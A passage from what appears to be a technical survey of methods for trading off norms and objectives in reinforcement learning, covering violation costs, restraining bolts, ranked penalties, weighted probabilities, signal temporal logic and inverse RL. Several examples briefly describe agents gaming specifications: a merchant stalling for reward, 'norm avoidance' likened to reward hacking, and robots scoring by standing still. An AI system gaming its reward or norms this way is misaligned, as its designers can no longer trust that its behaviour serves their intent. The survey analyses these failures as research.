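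The result also depends on how long "robotDamaged" stays true. The cost of 200 assumes that it is true for only one step. But the robot's health never recovers, so the proposition could just as reasonably stay true from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, vacuuming the glass would then cost 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000. Warning would cost less at every discount factor.

### When the cost is an ordinary reward

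For a norm of the form "always p", the automaton has one state for "p has held so far" and another for failure. If the agent keeps the norm on a step where p is false, the automaton fails for good, so the agent has to suspend the norm on every such step. If p is true, suspending costs w and gains nothing. The lowest possible violation cost of a trajectory is therefore

w(v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …)

where vₜ is 1 if p is false at step t and 0 otherwise. This is w times the discounted count of steps on which p is false. A Markovian reward of −w for each of those steps gives the same total with the sign reversed, so it makes the same policies optimal, without any automaton.

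Three of the robot's four norms are "always" norms. The fourth is in effect another, as long as every phone call ends: the robot never talks while the person is talking. A designer could have produced the same compromises with a weighted sum of four ordinary rewards: −1 for each step with a dirty floor, −5 for each step of talking over the person, −200 for damage and −40,000 for an injury. The scenarios show that weighted norms can lead to sensible behaviour, but not that temporal logic can do something rewards can't.

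Temporal logic adds expressive power when the current state isn't enough to determine whether a step breaks the norm, as with the care robot's consent rule. Even then, the penalty for violations is a Markovian reward on the product MDP, equal to −w for each suspension of the norm.

Because the planner adds up the costs of violating different norms, it also has the same limitation as any weighted sum. There may be no weights that lead it to choose a policy that breaks two norms moderately, even if people would prefer that policy to one that breaks either norm badly.

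### What the cost leaves out

The cost depends on how long a violation lasts, not on how serious it is. "roomsClean" is false whether one room is dirty or both. Once the robot has warned the person and left the glass on the floor, the norm is broken at every later step. A new mess in the other room then adds nothing to the cost, so the robot has no reason to clean it up. This didn't come up in the simulation because the person made no new messes in that scenario. A separate norm for each room would fix this, but the designer has to anticipate the problem.

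Discounting creates a different problem because it makes a future wrong count for less than a present one, and Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether it should. With a weight of 200 and a discount factor of 0.99, the delivery robot's cost for a wet step is 200 now, about 73 if it waits 100 steps to cross, and less than 0.01 if it waits 1,000. Waiting longer always lowers this cost, so the robot may never cross unless another norm adds a cost for waiting. Discounting also caps the cost of dirt at 100, however long the floor stays dirty, so the robot would never accept damage just to get a room clean.

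The alternatives have drawbacks too. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that planning for a fixed number of steps is just as short-sighted, and that temporary violations don't matter when using the long-run average cost per step.

The time and memory this method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms whose automata have two states each, the product MDP can have 1,024 times as many states and 1,024 times as many actions as the original, and so over a million times as many state-action pairs to evaluate. The planner also needs to know all the transition probabilities.

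In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) objected that the method resolves conflicts only between weighted norms that prescribe something. Legal and ethical systems also contain permissions, such as being allowed to turn right at a red light when it is safe, and definitions, such as the rule that turning right counts as proceeding. People can try to work these into LTL formulas by hand, but they may make mistakes.

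### Penalties for an agent that learns

Later work applied the same idea to agents that don't know the transition probabilities. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, gives an agent extra reward whenever it satisfies a formula about a finite trajectory. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that this can fail for conditional norms and proposed penalizing violations instead.

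In one example, a merchant earns 50 for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item delivered to a market. The norm is "if you are at a tree, do not take wood", and the merchant receives a reward r at each step unless it has just broken the norm. An "if … then" statement is also true when its condition is false, so the merchant earns r on every step away from the trees. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to be above 103.14 to stop the merchant from taking wood. But if r is above 59.99, the merchant does better by standing among bandits and repeatedly failing to escape, because this makes the run five steps longer, so no value of r makes it both obey the norm and finish its job.

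A normative restraining bolt penalises the merchant each time a formula describing the violation, here F (atTree ∧ takeWood), comes true. The merchant gets nothing for steps where the norm doesn't apply, so it has no reason to stall. This approach follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 that to call something obligatory is to say that failing to do it brings a sanction.

After a violation, the automaton must be able to detect another one. For most norms, it returns to its starting state. If a norm requires something at every step until a deadline, the automaton instead returns to the state it was in just before the violation, much as in norm suspension.

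Separate penalties can handle duties that arise only from a violation. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, but must slow down to leave more space in front if the car behind is closer than that. Joining the two rules with "and" doesn't work, because once the driver has broken the first, the combined formula is false whatever the driver does next.

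The merchant has a similar pair of norms. It should stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5), and if bandits attack it there, it should hand over its goods instead of fighting (penalty 120). When the map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, it handed over its goods and then avoided a second dangerous area, although that meant collecting less. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second one.

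Neufeld and colleagues represent an exception as a reward that cancels a penalty. Taking wood carries a penalty of 100, but taking it when the merchant has none also brings a reward of 100, so the merchant took wood exactly once. In another test, a penalty of 50 for failing to reach the market before sunset led the merchant to choose a shorter, less profitable route.

Most of these norms concern only the current step. The state already records whether the merchant is in a dangerous area, under attack or carrying wood, so ordinary Markovian penalties would have had the same effect. The deadline is the one norm that may need an automaton, if the state doesn't record whether the merchant has been to the market.

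A learning agent can also exploit exceptions. A merchant could dump its wood to regain permission to take more, if the rewards made this worthwhile. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls such behavior "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

### From a ranking to penalties

The 2024 penalties came from trial and error. A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan presented a method in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* in which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm sets the penalties. Each norm becomes a separate objective with a reward of −1 per violation, and the agent's own task ranks last. The target is the lexicographically optimal policy, which has the lowest expected discounted number of violations of the top norm, with ties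 broken by each lower norm in turn and finally by the task.

The algorithm finds the penalties in three stages:

1. *Convex hull value iteration* computes the policies that are best for some set of positive weights. It works like ordinary value iteration, but for each state it stores a whole set of value lists instead of a single number.
2. The algorithm selects the policy that best fits the ranking.
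3. A linear program finds the smallest penalties, measured by their sum, that give this policy a higher weighted total than every other policy in the set.

The method therefore works out how large the weights have to be to imitate a strict ranking. For the merchant, the answers were lower than the penalties set by hand:

| Norm | Set by hand | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas | 5 | 2.9 |
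| If attacked there, hand over the goods | 120 | 67.7 |
| Do not take wood | 100 | 88.1 |

In another test, the norms conflicted. The merchant's top priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market led through one. Given only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. Given both, it crossed one dangerous area and avoided the next. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked norm had the larger penalty because the merchant's own rewards already draw it to the market, while the penalty for danger has to outweigh the extra goods it could collect by taking the dangerous path.

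The agent learns separate value estimates for each norm, so norms can be switched on and off. In one test, the merchant's permission to take wood when carrying none took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the others alone. The designer may have to solve the linear program again after a change, but doesn't have to repeat the first stage. However, the estimates describe what happens if the agent keeps following the policy it was trained on. Choosing actions with new weights can improve on that policy, but doesn't guarantee the best policy for the new norms.

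The first stage is the bottleneck. In the worst case, the set includes every deterministic policy, of which there are about 95 trillion with 5 actions and 20 product states. For the two conflicting norms, the computation took about two and a half hours on one server core and needed up to 256 GB of memory.

### Rankings that allow exceptions

A strict ranking can be the wrong target when outcomes depend on chance. If avoiding collisions is a self-driving car's top norm, the best policy is to stay in the garage, since every trip carries some risk. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), a follow-up paper, gives this example and replaces the strict ranking with a softer one.

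Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a different objection to the earlier method that the ordered bolts build on. A fixed ranking gives two moral considerations the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but many philosophers think a promise could matter more than someone's welfare in other situations. A softer ranking doesn't fully answer this, because the weights still don't change with the situation. The designer would have to write the relevant circumstances into the norms.

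Neufeld and colleagues no longer compute the penalties exactly. They try out different penalties, train agents with them and score the resulting behaviour:

score = (average game score)/(highest possible score) + Σᵢ b^k(i) × (compliance with norm i)

Compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and falls towards 0 as violations increase. The norm's rank is k(i), with higher numbers for more important norms, and b controls how strict the ranking is. With b = 10 and two norms ranked 1 and 2, losing one percentage point of compliance with the more important norm is worthwhile if it gains more than ten points on the other. A very large b would restore the strict ranking.

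They tested this in the game *Pac-Man*, where the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat ghosts for 200 points each. One norm forbids eating ghosts, and another requires eating one before the score reaches 100. A third requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, another duty that arises from a violation. For each set of norms, the search tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. For the ban alone, the search selected a penalty of 1,637.

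The researchers then trained 20 agents for each set of norms and ran each one for 10,000 games. These are averages for the better of two standard learning algorithms, except in the first row, where the agents had no norms and used the second algorithm, PPO:

| Norms | Ghosts eaten per game | Deadlines missed per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% |
| Never eat a ghost | 0.009 | – | 93% |
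| Eat a ghost before 100 points | – | 0.056 | 83% |
| Both | 1.03 | 0.036 | 82% |
| Both, and stop after eating one | 1.10 | 0.033 | 90% |

When the first two norms conflict and the deadline has priority, the agents should ideally eat exactly one ghost, and they came close. But with the other algorithm, DQN, they missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. On the plain ban, both algorithms did better than two methods that plan with an explicit model of the game and the norms. The planning methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, although they trained on fewer samples.

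The value of b made a clear difference when the deadline ranked above a milder ban that allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. Raising b reduced missed deadlines only slightly but sharply increased violations of the ban. The designer no longer has to set the penalties, but in choosing b must still judge how many more violations of one norm to accept for fewer of another.

The agents in the table received a list of facts about the game, such as where the ghosts were. Others received images of the screen, together with the automata's states. These agents learned the ban well, with 0.0009 violations per game, and learned the deadline on its own less reliably. When the two norms conflicted, training failed. The agents didn't learn that accepting the immediate penalty for eating a ghost could prevent the penalty for missing the deadline, which comes long after the moves that caused it.

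## Trading off probabilities and degrees of satisfaction

When an agent can't satisfy all its formulas, a designer can compare policies by counting violations, or by finding the probability of satisfying each formula and weighting or ranking the formulas. Probabilities don't help with a formula that every policy is certain to violate, because the probability of satisfying it is always 0. The designer can instead score how fully each run satisfies the formula, but these scores depend on units, as rewards do.

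### Weighting probabilities

For formulas φ₁ to φₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, the agent maximises

w₁Pr(φ₁) + w₂Pr(φ₂) + … + wₙPr(φₙ)

where Pr(φᵢ) is the probability that φᵢ comes true under the agent's policy. Probabilities have no units, so the weights have a clear meaning. If w₁ is twice w₂, the designer would give up two percentage points of Pr(φ₂) for one point of Pr(φ₁).

Hahn and colleagues give the example of a bet on two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. The agent decides how many times to flip both coins, up to four, or it can simply set both to heads. It wants the first coin never to show heads (G ¬heads₁) and the second to show heads at some point (F heads₂). With n flips, these formulas hold with probabilities (11/12)ⁿ and 1 − (3/4)ⁿ. If the two weights add up to 1, the choices compare as follows:

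| Choice | Pr(G ¬heads₁) | Pr(F heads₂) | Best if the weight on the first formula is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1 | 0 | above 0.750 |
| One flip | 0.917 | 0.250 | 0.711 to 0.750 |
| Two flips | 0.840 | 0.438 | 0.668 to 0.711 |
| Three flips | 0.770 | 0.578 | 0.622 to 0.668 |
| Four flips | 0.706 | 0.684 | 0.309 to 0.622 |
| Set both to heads | 0 | 1 | below 0.309 |

The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rows. A fourth flip lowers the first probability by 0.0642 and raises the second by 0.1055, so it is worthwhile if the weight on the first formula is below 0.1055/(0.1055 + 0.0642), or about 0.622. At equal weights, four flips score 0.695 and three score 0.674. The researchers' learning agent also settled on four flips. As with rewards, a small change in weight can have a large effect. Lowering the first weight from 0.31 to 0.30 reduces the first formula's probability from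 0.706 to 0.

Every row of the table is best for some weights, so this trade-off curve has no dents. No such curve has dents if the agent can choose between policies by tossing a coin, because satisfaction probabilities average out just as expected rewards do. Such curves can have dents if the designer rules out random policies.

Finding the whole curve is harder. Hahn and colleagues summarise 2007 results by Kousha Etessami and others, who proved that no algorithm can always compute it exactly in polynomial time, because it can have too many corners to list. However, an algorithm can check in time polynomial in the size of the MDP whether some policy reaches a given minimum probability for every formula. That policy may need both memory and randomness. The curve can also be approximated efficiently, usually by trying evenly spaced weights. Hahn and colleagues did this for a simplified game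 of blackjack, with one formula for winning and another for winning or drawing. They tried 15 weightings, which took about 25 seconds each, and got strategies ranging from cautious to aggressive.

Maximising a weighted sum of probabilities can also give a good compromise when the formulas can't all be true. In the puzzle of the seven bridges of Königsberg, no walk crosses every bridge exactly once. If we join the seven requirements with "and", the combined formula has probability 0 whichever walk the agent takes. Hahn and colleagues instead gave each bridge its own formula and an equal weight, so the agent maximised the expected number of bridges it crossed exactly once. It learned to cross six, the most possible.

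Learning from several formulas requires an extra step because their accepting transitions can come at different times. Suppose a robot should keep returning to both the kitchen and the hall. In the translation for a single formula, each accepting transition has a small chance of ending the run with a reward. If a visit to the kitchen could end the run this way, the robot would be rewarded for only one formula even though it was satisfying both. Hahn and colleagues therefore add a tracker that records which formulas have had an accepting transition, and let the agent choose when to "cash in". Cashing in has a small chance of ending the run with a reward equal to the total weight of the recorded formulas. Otherwise, the tracker resets and the run continues. The robot does best if it visits both rooms each time before cashing in.

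### Weighting is different from "and"

A weighted sum depends only on each formula's separate probability, not on whether the formulas come true in the same runs. Suppose an agent has two actions. The first satisfies both formulas with probability 0.4 and otherwise neither. The second always satisfies exactly one, each with probability 0.5.

| Action | Pr(φ₁) | Pr(φ₂) | Pr(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
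| Both or neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exactly one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With any weights that add up to 1, the first action scores 0.4 and the second 0.5, so the agent takes the second. An agent that maximises the probability of φ₁ ∧ φ₂ takes the first. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) use an example of this kind in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* to show that the two objectives are different. They consider neither more natural, and say the choice depends on the goals, the agents and the environment. If a robot has to bring a patient a pill and a glass of water to swallow it with, one may be useless without the other, so maximising the probability of achieving both fits better. If it has to deliver letters to two people, delivering one is better than delivering none, so weights fit better.

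A designer can also combine the two by giving φ₁ ∧ φ₂ its own weight. If φ₁ and φ₂ each have weight 1 and their conjunction has weight v, the first action scores 0.8 + 0.4v and the second scores 1, so the agent takes the first if v is above 0.5. In this way, weighted probabilities can represent any utility that depends only on which formulas a run satisfies. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each formula, so ten formulas could need over a thousand weights.

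Hammond and colleagues' algorithm, Almanac, learns to maximise a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities for a team of agents. The researchers proved that it converges, under certain conditions, as training continues without limit. In their tests on small random environments with one or two formulas, the weighted probability after 5,000 training episodes was usually between 0.1 and 0.3 away from the true optimum, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1.

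### Ranking the formulas

A designer can rank the formulas lexicographically instead of weighting them, so that the probability of satisfying a lower-ranked formula matters only between policies that tie on the higher-ranked ones.

Hahn and colleagues tested this with a robot on a 4-by-7 grid. When the robot moves, it goes either one or two squares in its chosen direction, each with probability 0.5 if there is room. It has three objectives:

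- keep visiting squares 1 and 2, or keep visiting squares 3 and 4
- never enter a dangerous square
- reach a charging square at some point

The order of priority changes what it does:

| Priorities | Keeps visiting | Never enters danger | Reaches a charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, then safety, then charging | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Safety, then visits, then charging | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Visits, then safety and charging with equal weight | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

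The third row combines ranking with weighting. Once safety and charging have equal weight, the robot accepts a drop of 0.25 in the probability of staying safe to gain 0.75 in the probability of charging.

In the first row, the robot goes to a charger only if it has already entered a dangerous square. The safety formula is then false whatever happens next, so entering more dangerous squares doesn't change its value. The same weakness is clearer in a smaller grid, where the robot has to keep visiting four squares and every way of doing so eventually takes it into a dangerous square. If the visits rank first, the probability of staying safe is 0 under every policy the robot may choose, so it has no reason to enter dangerous squares less often.

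As with rewards, large enough weights can reproduce a strict ranking in any finite MDP. Hahn and colleagues prove that it is enough to make each weight at least 1 + 1/p_min times the next one down. Here p_min is the smallest non-zero difference between any two stationary deterministic policies in the product MDP in their probability of satisfying any one formula. With two formulas and a weight of 1 on the lower one, a policy that is better on the top formula gains at least p_min × (1 + 1/p_min) = p_min + 1. It can lose at most 1 on the lower formula, so its weighted sum is always higher.

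However, p_min depends on transition probabilities that a learning agent doesn't know. The delivery robot's short route succeeds with probability 0.81 and its long route with probability 0.85. Suppose a second, lower-ranked formula requires a dry delivery within three steps, which only the short route can achieve. The robot will take the long route only if the first formula's weight is above 0.81/0.04 = 20.25, and the theorem gives a safe value of 26. If the long route instead succeeds with probability 0.815, the weight has to be above 162. A designer who can't tell 0.85 from 0.815 therefore doesn't know whether a weight of 26 is enough. In their experiments, Hahn and colleagues made each weight 10 or 20 times the next and tuned the learning settings by hand.

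Ranking can also stop an agent from delaying its task, as the delivery robot could by waiting at the shelf. Almanac learns a second, ordinary discounted value and uses it only to choose among policies with the highest weighted probability of satisfying the formulas. The agents then prefer faster policies, but only when these don't lower that probability.

### Leaving some rules unranked

A strict ranking requires a decision about every pair of rules, including pairs that nobody has decided on. Most people would rank avoiding a collision above both staying in lane and braking gently, but they may have no settled view on whether staying in lane matters more than braking gently. Rulebooks for automated driving allow for this by ranking only some pairs of rules.

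Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly a trajectory breaks it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that it breaks less badly. Suppose a car meets a cyclist and has three options:

| Option | Collision | Seconds outside the lane | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve around | None | 2 | None |
| Brake hard | None | 0 | Once |
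| Carry on | Yes | 0 | None |

Carrying on is worse than swerving or braking, because avoiding a collision has priority over both other rules. Swerving and braking are not comparable, so either is acceptable. A strict ranking would have forced a choice between them, and weights would have required an exchange rate between seconds outside the lane and hard braking. The rulebook needs no common unit because it compares each rule's score only with the same rule's score on another trajectory.

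The car still has to act, so the designer needs a tie-breaker for cases like this. The more pairs of rules the rulebook leaves unranked, the more often that tie-breaker determines what the car does.

### Scoring a run by its margin

Neither weights nor rankings help with a rule like G roomsClean, which the vacuuming robot is certain to break. One alternative is to measure how far a run is from satisfying a formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) does this for measured quantities such as distance or charge, and can also set time limits, as in "always, for the next ten seconds". Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the usual scoring rules. The score is called *robustness*, and works like a safety margin:

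- "f is above b" scores f − b.
- "And" takes the lowest score of its parts, and "or" takes the highest.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it doesn't.

Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 m from people and keep its battery above 20%. In one run, it gets as close as 1.5 m to someone and its battery falls to 21%, so its margins are 0.5 m and 1 percentage point. In another, it gets as close as 1.4 m and its battery falls to 40%, so its margins are 0.4 m and 20 points. If we score each run by its smallest margin, ignoring units, the first run scores higher, with 0.5 against 0.4. But if we measure distance in centimetres, the smallest margins are 1 and 20, so the second run scores higher.

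Changing units in this way never turns a satisfied formula into a violated one, because it doesn't change whether a margin is positive. It only changes the ranking among runs that satisfy the formula, or among runs that don't, but that ranking is the reason for using margins.

When a rule is broken, its margin measures how badly, and its violation cost measures for how long. Suppose a rule says that there must always be less than 5 g of dirt on the floor. A floor with 8 g has a margin of −3 and one with 80 g has a margin of −75, so the margin can distinguish a slightly dirty floor from a filthy one, which a true-or-false formula can't do. But the margin for 8 g is −3 whether the floor stays that way for one step or forever. The violation cost from the last section rises with the length of the violation, but is the same for 8 g as for 80 g.

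The designer also has to decide whether to maximise the expected margin or the probability that the margin is positive. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues note that earlier research on learning with STL considered both. The two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy always keeps a margin of 0.1 m, while another has a margin of 2 m in 90% of runs and −1 m in the rest. The second has a higher expected margin (1.7 m against 0.1 m), but it breaks the rule in one run out of ten.

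Margins are also awkward for a learning agent, because the final score isn't known until the period is over. Suppose the robot must stay more than 1 m from people for 100 steps, and its closest approach in the first 40 was 1.5 m. We then know only that its final margin will be between −1 m and 0.5 m. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compute such intervals during the run. They trigger the transitions of reward machines with formulas about short periods, whose intervals are more informative, and keep formulas about long periods for judging complete runs. An agent can have several reward machines, and its total reward is a weighted sum of theirs, so the designer has to choose weights here too.

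### Putting weights inside the formula

The minimum rises only when the worst requirement improves. In the run with margins of 0.5 m and 1 point, with distance in metres, a fuller battery wouldn't raise the score. Some kind of average can replace the minimum. According to El Mabsout and colleagues, a weighted version of STL from 2020 does this with smoothed minimums and arithmetic and geometric means, so that users can express preferences between competing requirements.

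With an arithmetic mean, the sign of the score no longer indicates whether the formula is true. A robot that comes 0.5 m too close to someone but has 20 points of battery to spare gets an average of 9.75, although it broke a rule.

Multiplying each margin by a weight before taking the minimum keeps that link, but a designer who raises a weight to make a requirement more important gets that effect only when the requirement is violated. The weight works like a change of units, so multiplying the distance margin by 100 is the same as measuring it in centimetres instead of metres. While the robot is far enough from people, a larger weight raises the distance score, which makes it less likely to be the lowest and so gives it less influence on the result. Once the robot is too close, the score is negative, and a larger weight lowers it further, which makes it more likely to determine the result.

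### Formulas that are partly true

Another approach is to let each atomic proposition be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) does this for LTL on finite trajectories. "Not" turns a value x into 1 − x, and the other operators use minimums and maximums as in STL.

Their example is the cart-pole task, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The proposition "balanced" has the value

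(0.209 − |angle|)/0.209

with the angle in radians, or 0 if the pole leans further than 0.209. A pole leaning by 0.1 radians is therefore 52% balanced. A second proposition measures how far the cart has got towards its goal. The agent earns 4 times the value of G balanced plus 2 times the value of F G reachGoal.

As with rescaled rewards, the choice of scale acts like a weight. If the limit for the pole were 0.4 radians instead of 0.209, the same lean would count as 75% balanced.

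When the agent violates a safety formula, it receives a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run and no rewards from any other formula. As in a strict ranking, later progress cannot make up for the violation. The agent also has nothing left to gain after its first violation, much like the grid robot once it has entered danger.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded formulas with ordinary true-or-false ones and with the rewards that came with 12 standard test environments. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training, so the results reflect both how fast it learned and how well. These are five of the 12:

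| Environment | Original reward | True-or-false formulas | Graded formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Sokoban (push boxes) | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

Graded formulas did better than true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, most clearly where the agent controls physical movement and can tell when it is getting closer to the goal. The exception was Frozen Lake, although the paper says graded formulas consistently match or outperform the others. The researchers explain that distance can mislead an agent in a small grid, because the shortest line to the goal may run through an obstacle.

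The original, hand-written rewards did best in nine of the 12. Some of these rewards use information that the agent doesn't have, which the formulas weren't allowed to use. On the other hand, the measure of success could favour the graded formulas. In the cart-pole task, this measure is the average of the same two values that the graded formulas reward, yet the original reward scored 44.7% and the graded formulas scored 33.3%.

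### Logical operators for combining rewards

Some researchers have instead used "and" and "or" to combine ordinary rewards, in languages without temporal operators. These languages offer another way to write the nonlinear functions that can pick compromises a weighted sum misses.

*Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues) assumes that every objective has a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. "And" takes the lower of two rewards, and "or" takes the higher. A user can also set a threshold, so "dust at least half the house and sweep as much as possible" becomes (dust ≥ 0.5) ∧ sweep. The combined reward is 0 until half the house is dusted, and after that it equals the reward for sweeping.

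The researchers wanted to let people give an agent new instructions without retraining it. They generated 50,000 random formulas about staying on a road, avoiding hazards and moving right across a grid. They trained one agent on these formulas and tested it on 100 new ones. It did nearly as well as agents trained separately on each test formula, with the same amount of experience. The performance gap grew with larger grids and more objectives.

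The paper argues that formal languages can express everything that weights can, and more, but the language it proposes can't. The paper's own example of a weighting is that dusting is twice as important as sweeping, and the language can't express "twice as important". At any moment, a formula's value depends on at most one of the rewards, so a formula can't represent trading a little of one for a little of another.

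The paper also compares its agent with one trained on weights, for which it translates "sweep and vacuum" into a weight of 1 on each. The two objectives differ because a minimum, unlike a sum, favours balanced rewards. The agents performed about equally well in this test, but that doesn't show that "and" means the same as equal weights.

Another limitation is that the formula scores each step separately, so a robot that alternates between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 0 on every step. Fulfillment Priority Logic, El Mabsout and colleagues' power-mean method, avoids this by combining each objective's expected total. The same robot scores about 0.5 on each objective, and so about 0.5 for "and".

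A less obvious problem with the paper's "and" is that brackets matter. With the geometric mean, (x ∧ y) ∧ z equals x^(1/4) · y^(1/4) · z^(1/2), so z counts for twice as much as x or y. If the brackets are around y and z instead, x counts for more. The paper acknowledges that grouping can change the result. People can ignore the brackets with an ordinary "and", so a reader could easily miss that they act as weights here.

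The bonus mentioned earlier sets the priorities. A positive bonus δ changes a score u to (u + δ)/(1 + δ). In a simulated Moon landing, saving fuel has a bonus of 0.5, touching down has 0.1, and getting near the landing site has none. An agent that scores 0 on all three gets adjusted scores of 0.33, 0.09 and 0. The combination gives most weight to the lowest scores, so the agent first learns to approach the site, then to land, and then to save fuel.

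The clearest evidence for this approach comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot meant to move forward. The standard reward combines a bonus for staying upright with the robot's speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so agents often earned about 1,000 by standing still. The logical version requires every part of the robot to move forward, and standing still scores almost 0. After 48,000 steps of training, agents that used the logical version averaged 2,289 on the standard reward, compared with 750 for agents that didn't. The researchers note that their algorithm learns quickly but that other methods can end up performing better with longer training.

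## Learning the trade-off from observed behaviour

People often can't say how much a dirty floor matters compared with an interruption, but their behaviour may show it. Both traditions have methods that infer objectives, or the weights on them, from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of someone acting as they should. In both, many different objectives and weights lead to the same behaviour, so demonstrations usually narrow down the trade-off without determining it exactly.

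### From behaviour to rewards

In many versions of inverse reinforcement learning, the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "the floor is dirty" and "the robot is interrupting". The learner looks for weights for which the best policy produces, on average, as much of each feature as the demonstrator did. Suppose the demonstrator averages three steps with a dirty floor and one interruption per run, while the best policy for the learner's current weights averages one such step and four interruptions. The learner should put more weight on avoiding interruptions.

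Matching the demonstrator's behaviour is not enough to determine the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. For this reason, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out that if someone always picks option a over b and c, we can't tell whether they prefer b to c, which we need to know when a is unavailable. Algorithms therefore add a criterion for choosing among the possible explanations. Maximum entropy methods, for instance, choose the one that keeps behaviour as random as the data allow.

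An ordinary inverse method returns one reward, even if the demonstrator was compromising between several objectives or the data came from several people. The two earlier methods that Kasenberg and Scheutz compared with their own each handle one of these cases. Babes and colleagues' (2011) clustering method alternates between estimating which cluster each trajectory belongs to and fitting a reward to each cluster. It can separate a tidy demonstrator from a quiet one, but it doesn't produce a compromise between them. Saitake and Arai's (2016) method learns the weights behind a compromise, but the objectives must be given.

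### Learning weights from behaviour and from questions

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn both the rewards and the weights, in two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time, such as comfort, and say how much better one is than the other. A neural network learns a reward for each value from these comparisons. The second stage infers how much weight a particular agent puts on each value:

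1. The algorithm records how often the agent takes each action in each state.
2. It guesses a set of weights and adds up the weighted rewards.
3. It computes a policy for this combined reward. The policy is random, but better actions are more likely.
4. It compares the two sets of frequencies. If the agent collects more of some value's reward than the policy does, the algorithm raises the weight on that value.
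5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the frequencies match.

The researchers tested this on simulated firefighters who weigh professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The algorithm recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, as 0.401 and 0.601.

In a second test, simulated drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network, weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies produced the same routes as the drivers, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the algorithm returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The researchers explain that driving on fast roads in this network also uses less fuel, so weight on sustainability can stand in for weight on efficiency. The learned weights matched this driver's preferences in 95% of random route pairs, the lowest figure for any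 of the ten drivers. If the city opened a fast road that took a lot of fuel to drive on, the learned weights might lead to routes that avoid it, even for a driver who doesn't care about fuel.

The tests also differ in how the agents choose actions, which probably matters. The firefighters act partly at random, so a small change in their weights changes how often they take each action. The drivers always take the best route, and a small change in weights usually doesn't change that route. An agent that makes occasional poor choices can therefore reveal more about its priorities than a perfect one, provided the learner has the right model of its mistakes. The algorithm also had ideal data in both tests, because the researchers computed the frequencies from each agent's actual policy instead of estimating them from sample runs.

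Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, get the weights by asking. Their method first learns one reward from each expert's demonstrations. It does this by training a policy to imitate the expert alongside a classifier that tries to tell the two apart. The agent then shows a person pairs of its own runs and asks which is better. If r(A) is the list of total rewards for run A, the method assumes that the person prefers A to B with probability

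exp(w · r(A)) / (exp(w · r(A)) + exp(w · r(B)))

An option whose weighted total is higher by 1 is therefore chosen about 73% of the time. The method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it after every answer. It picks pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

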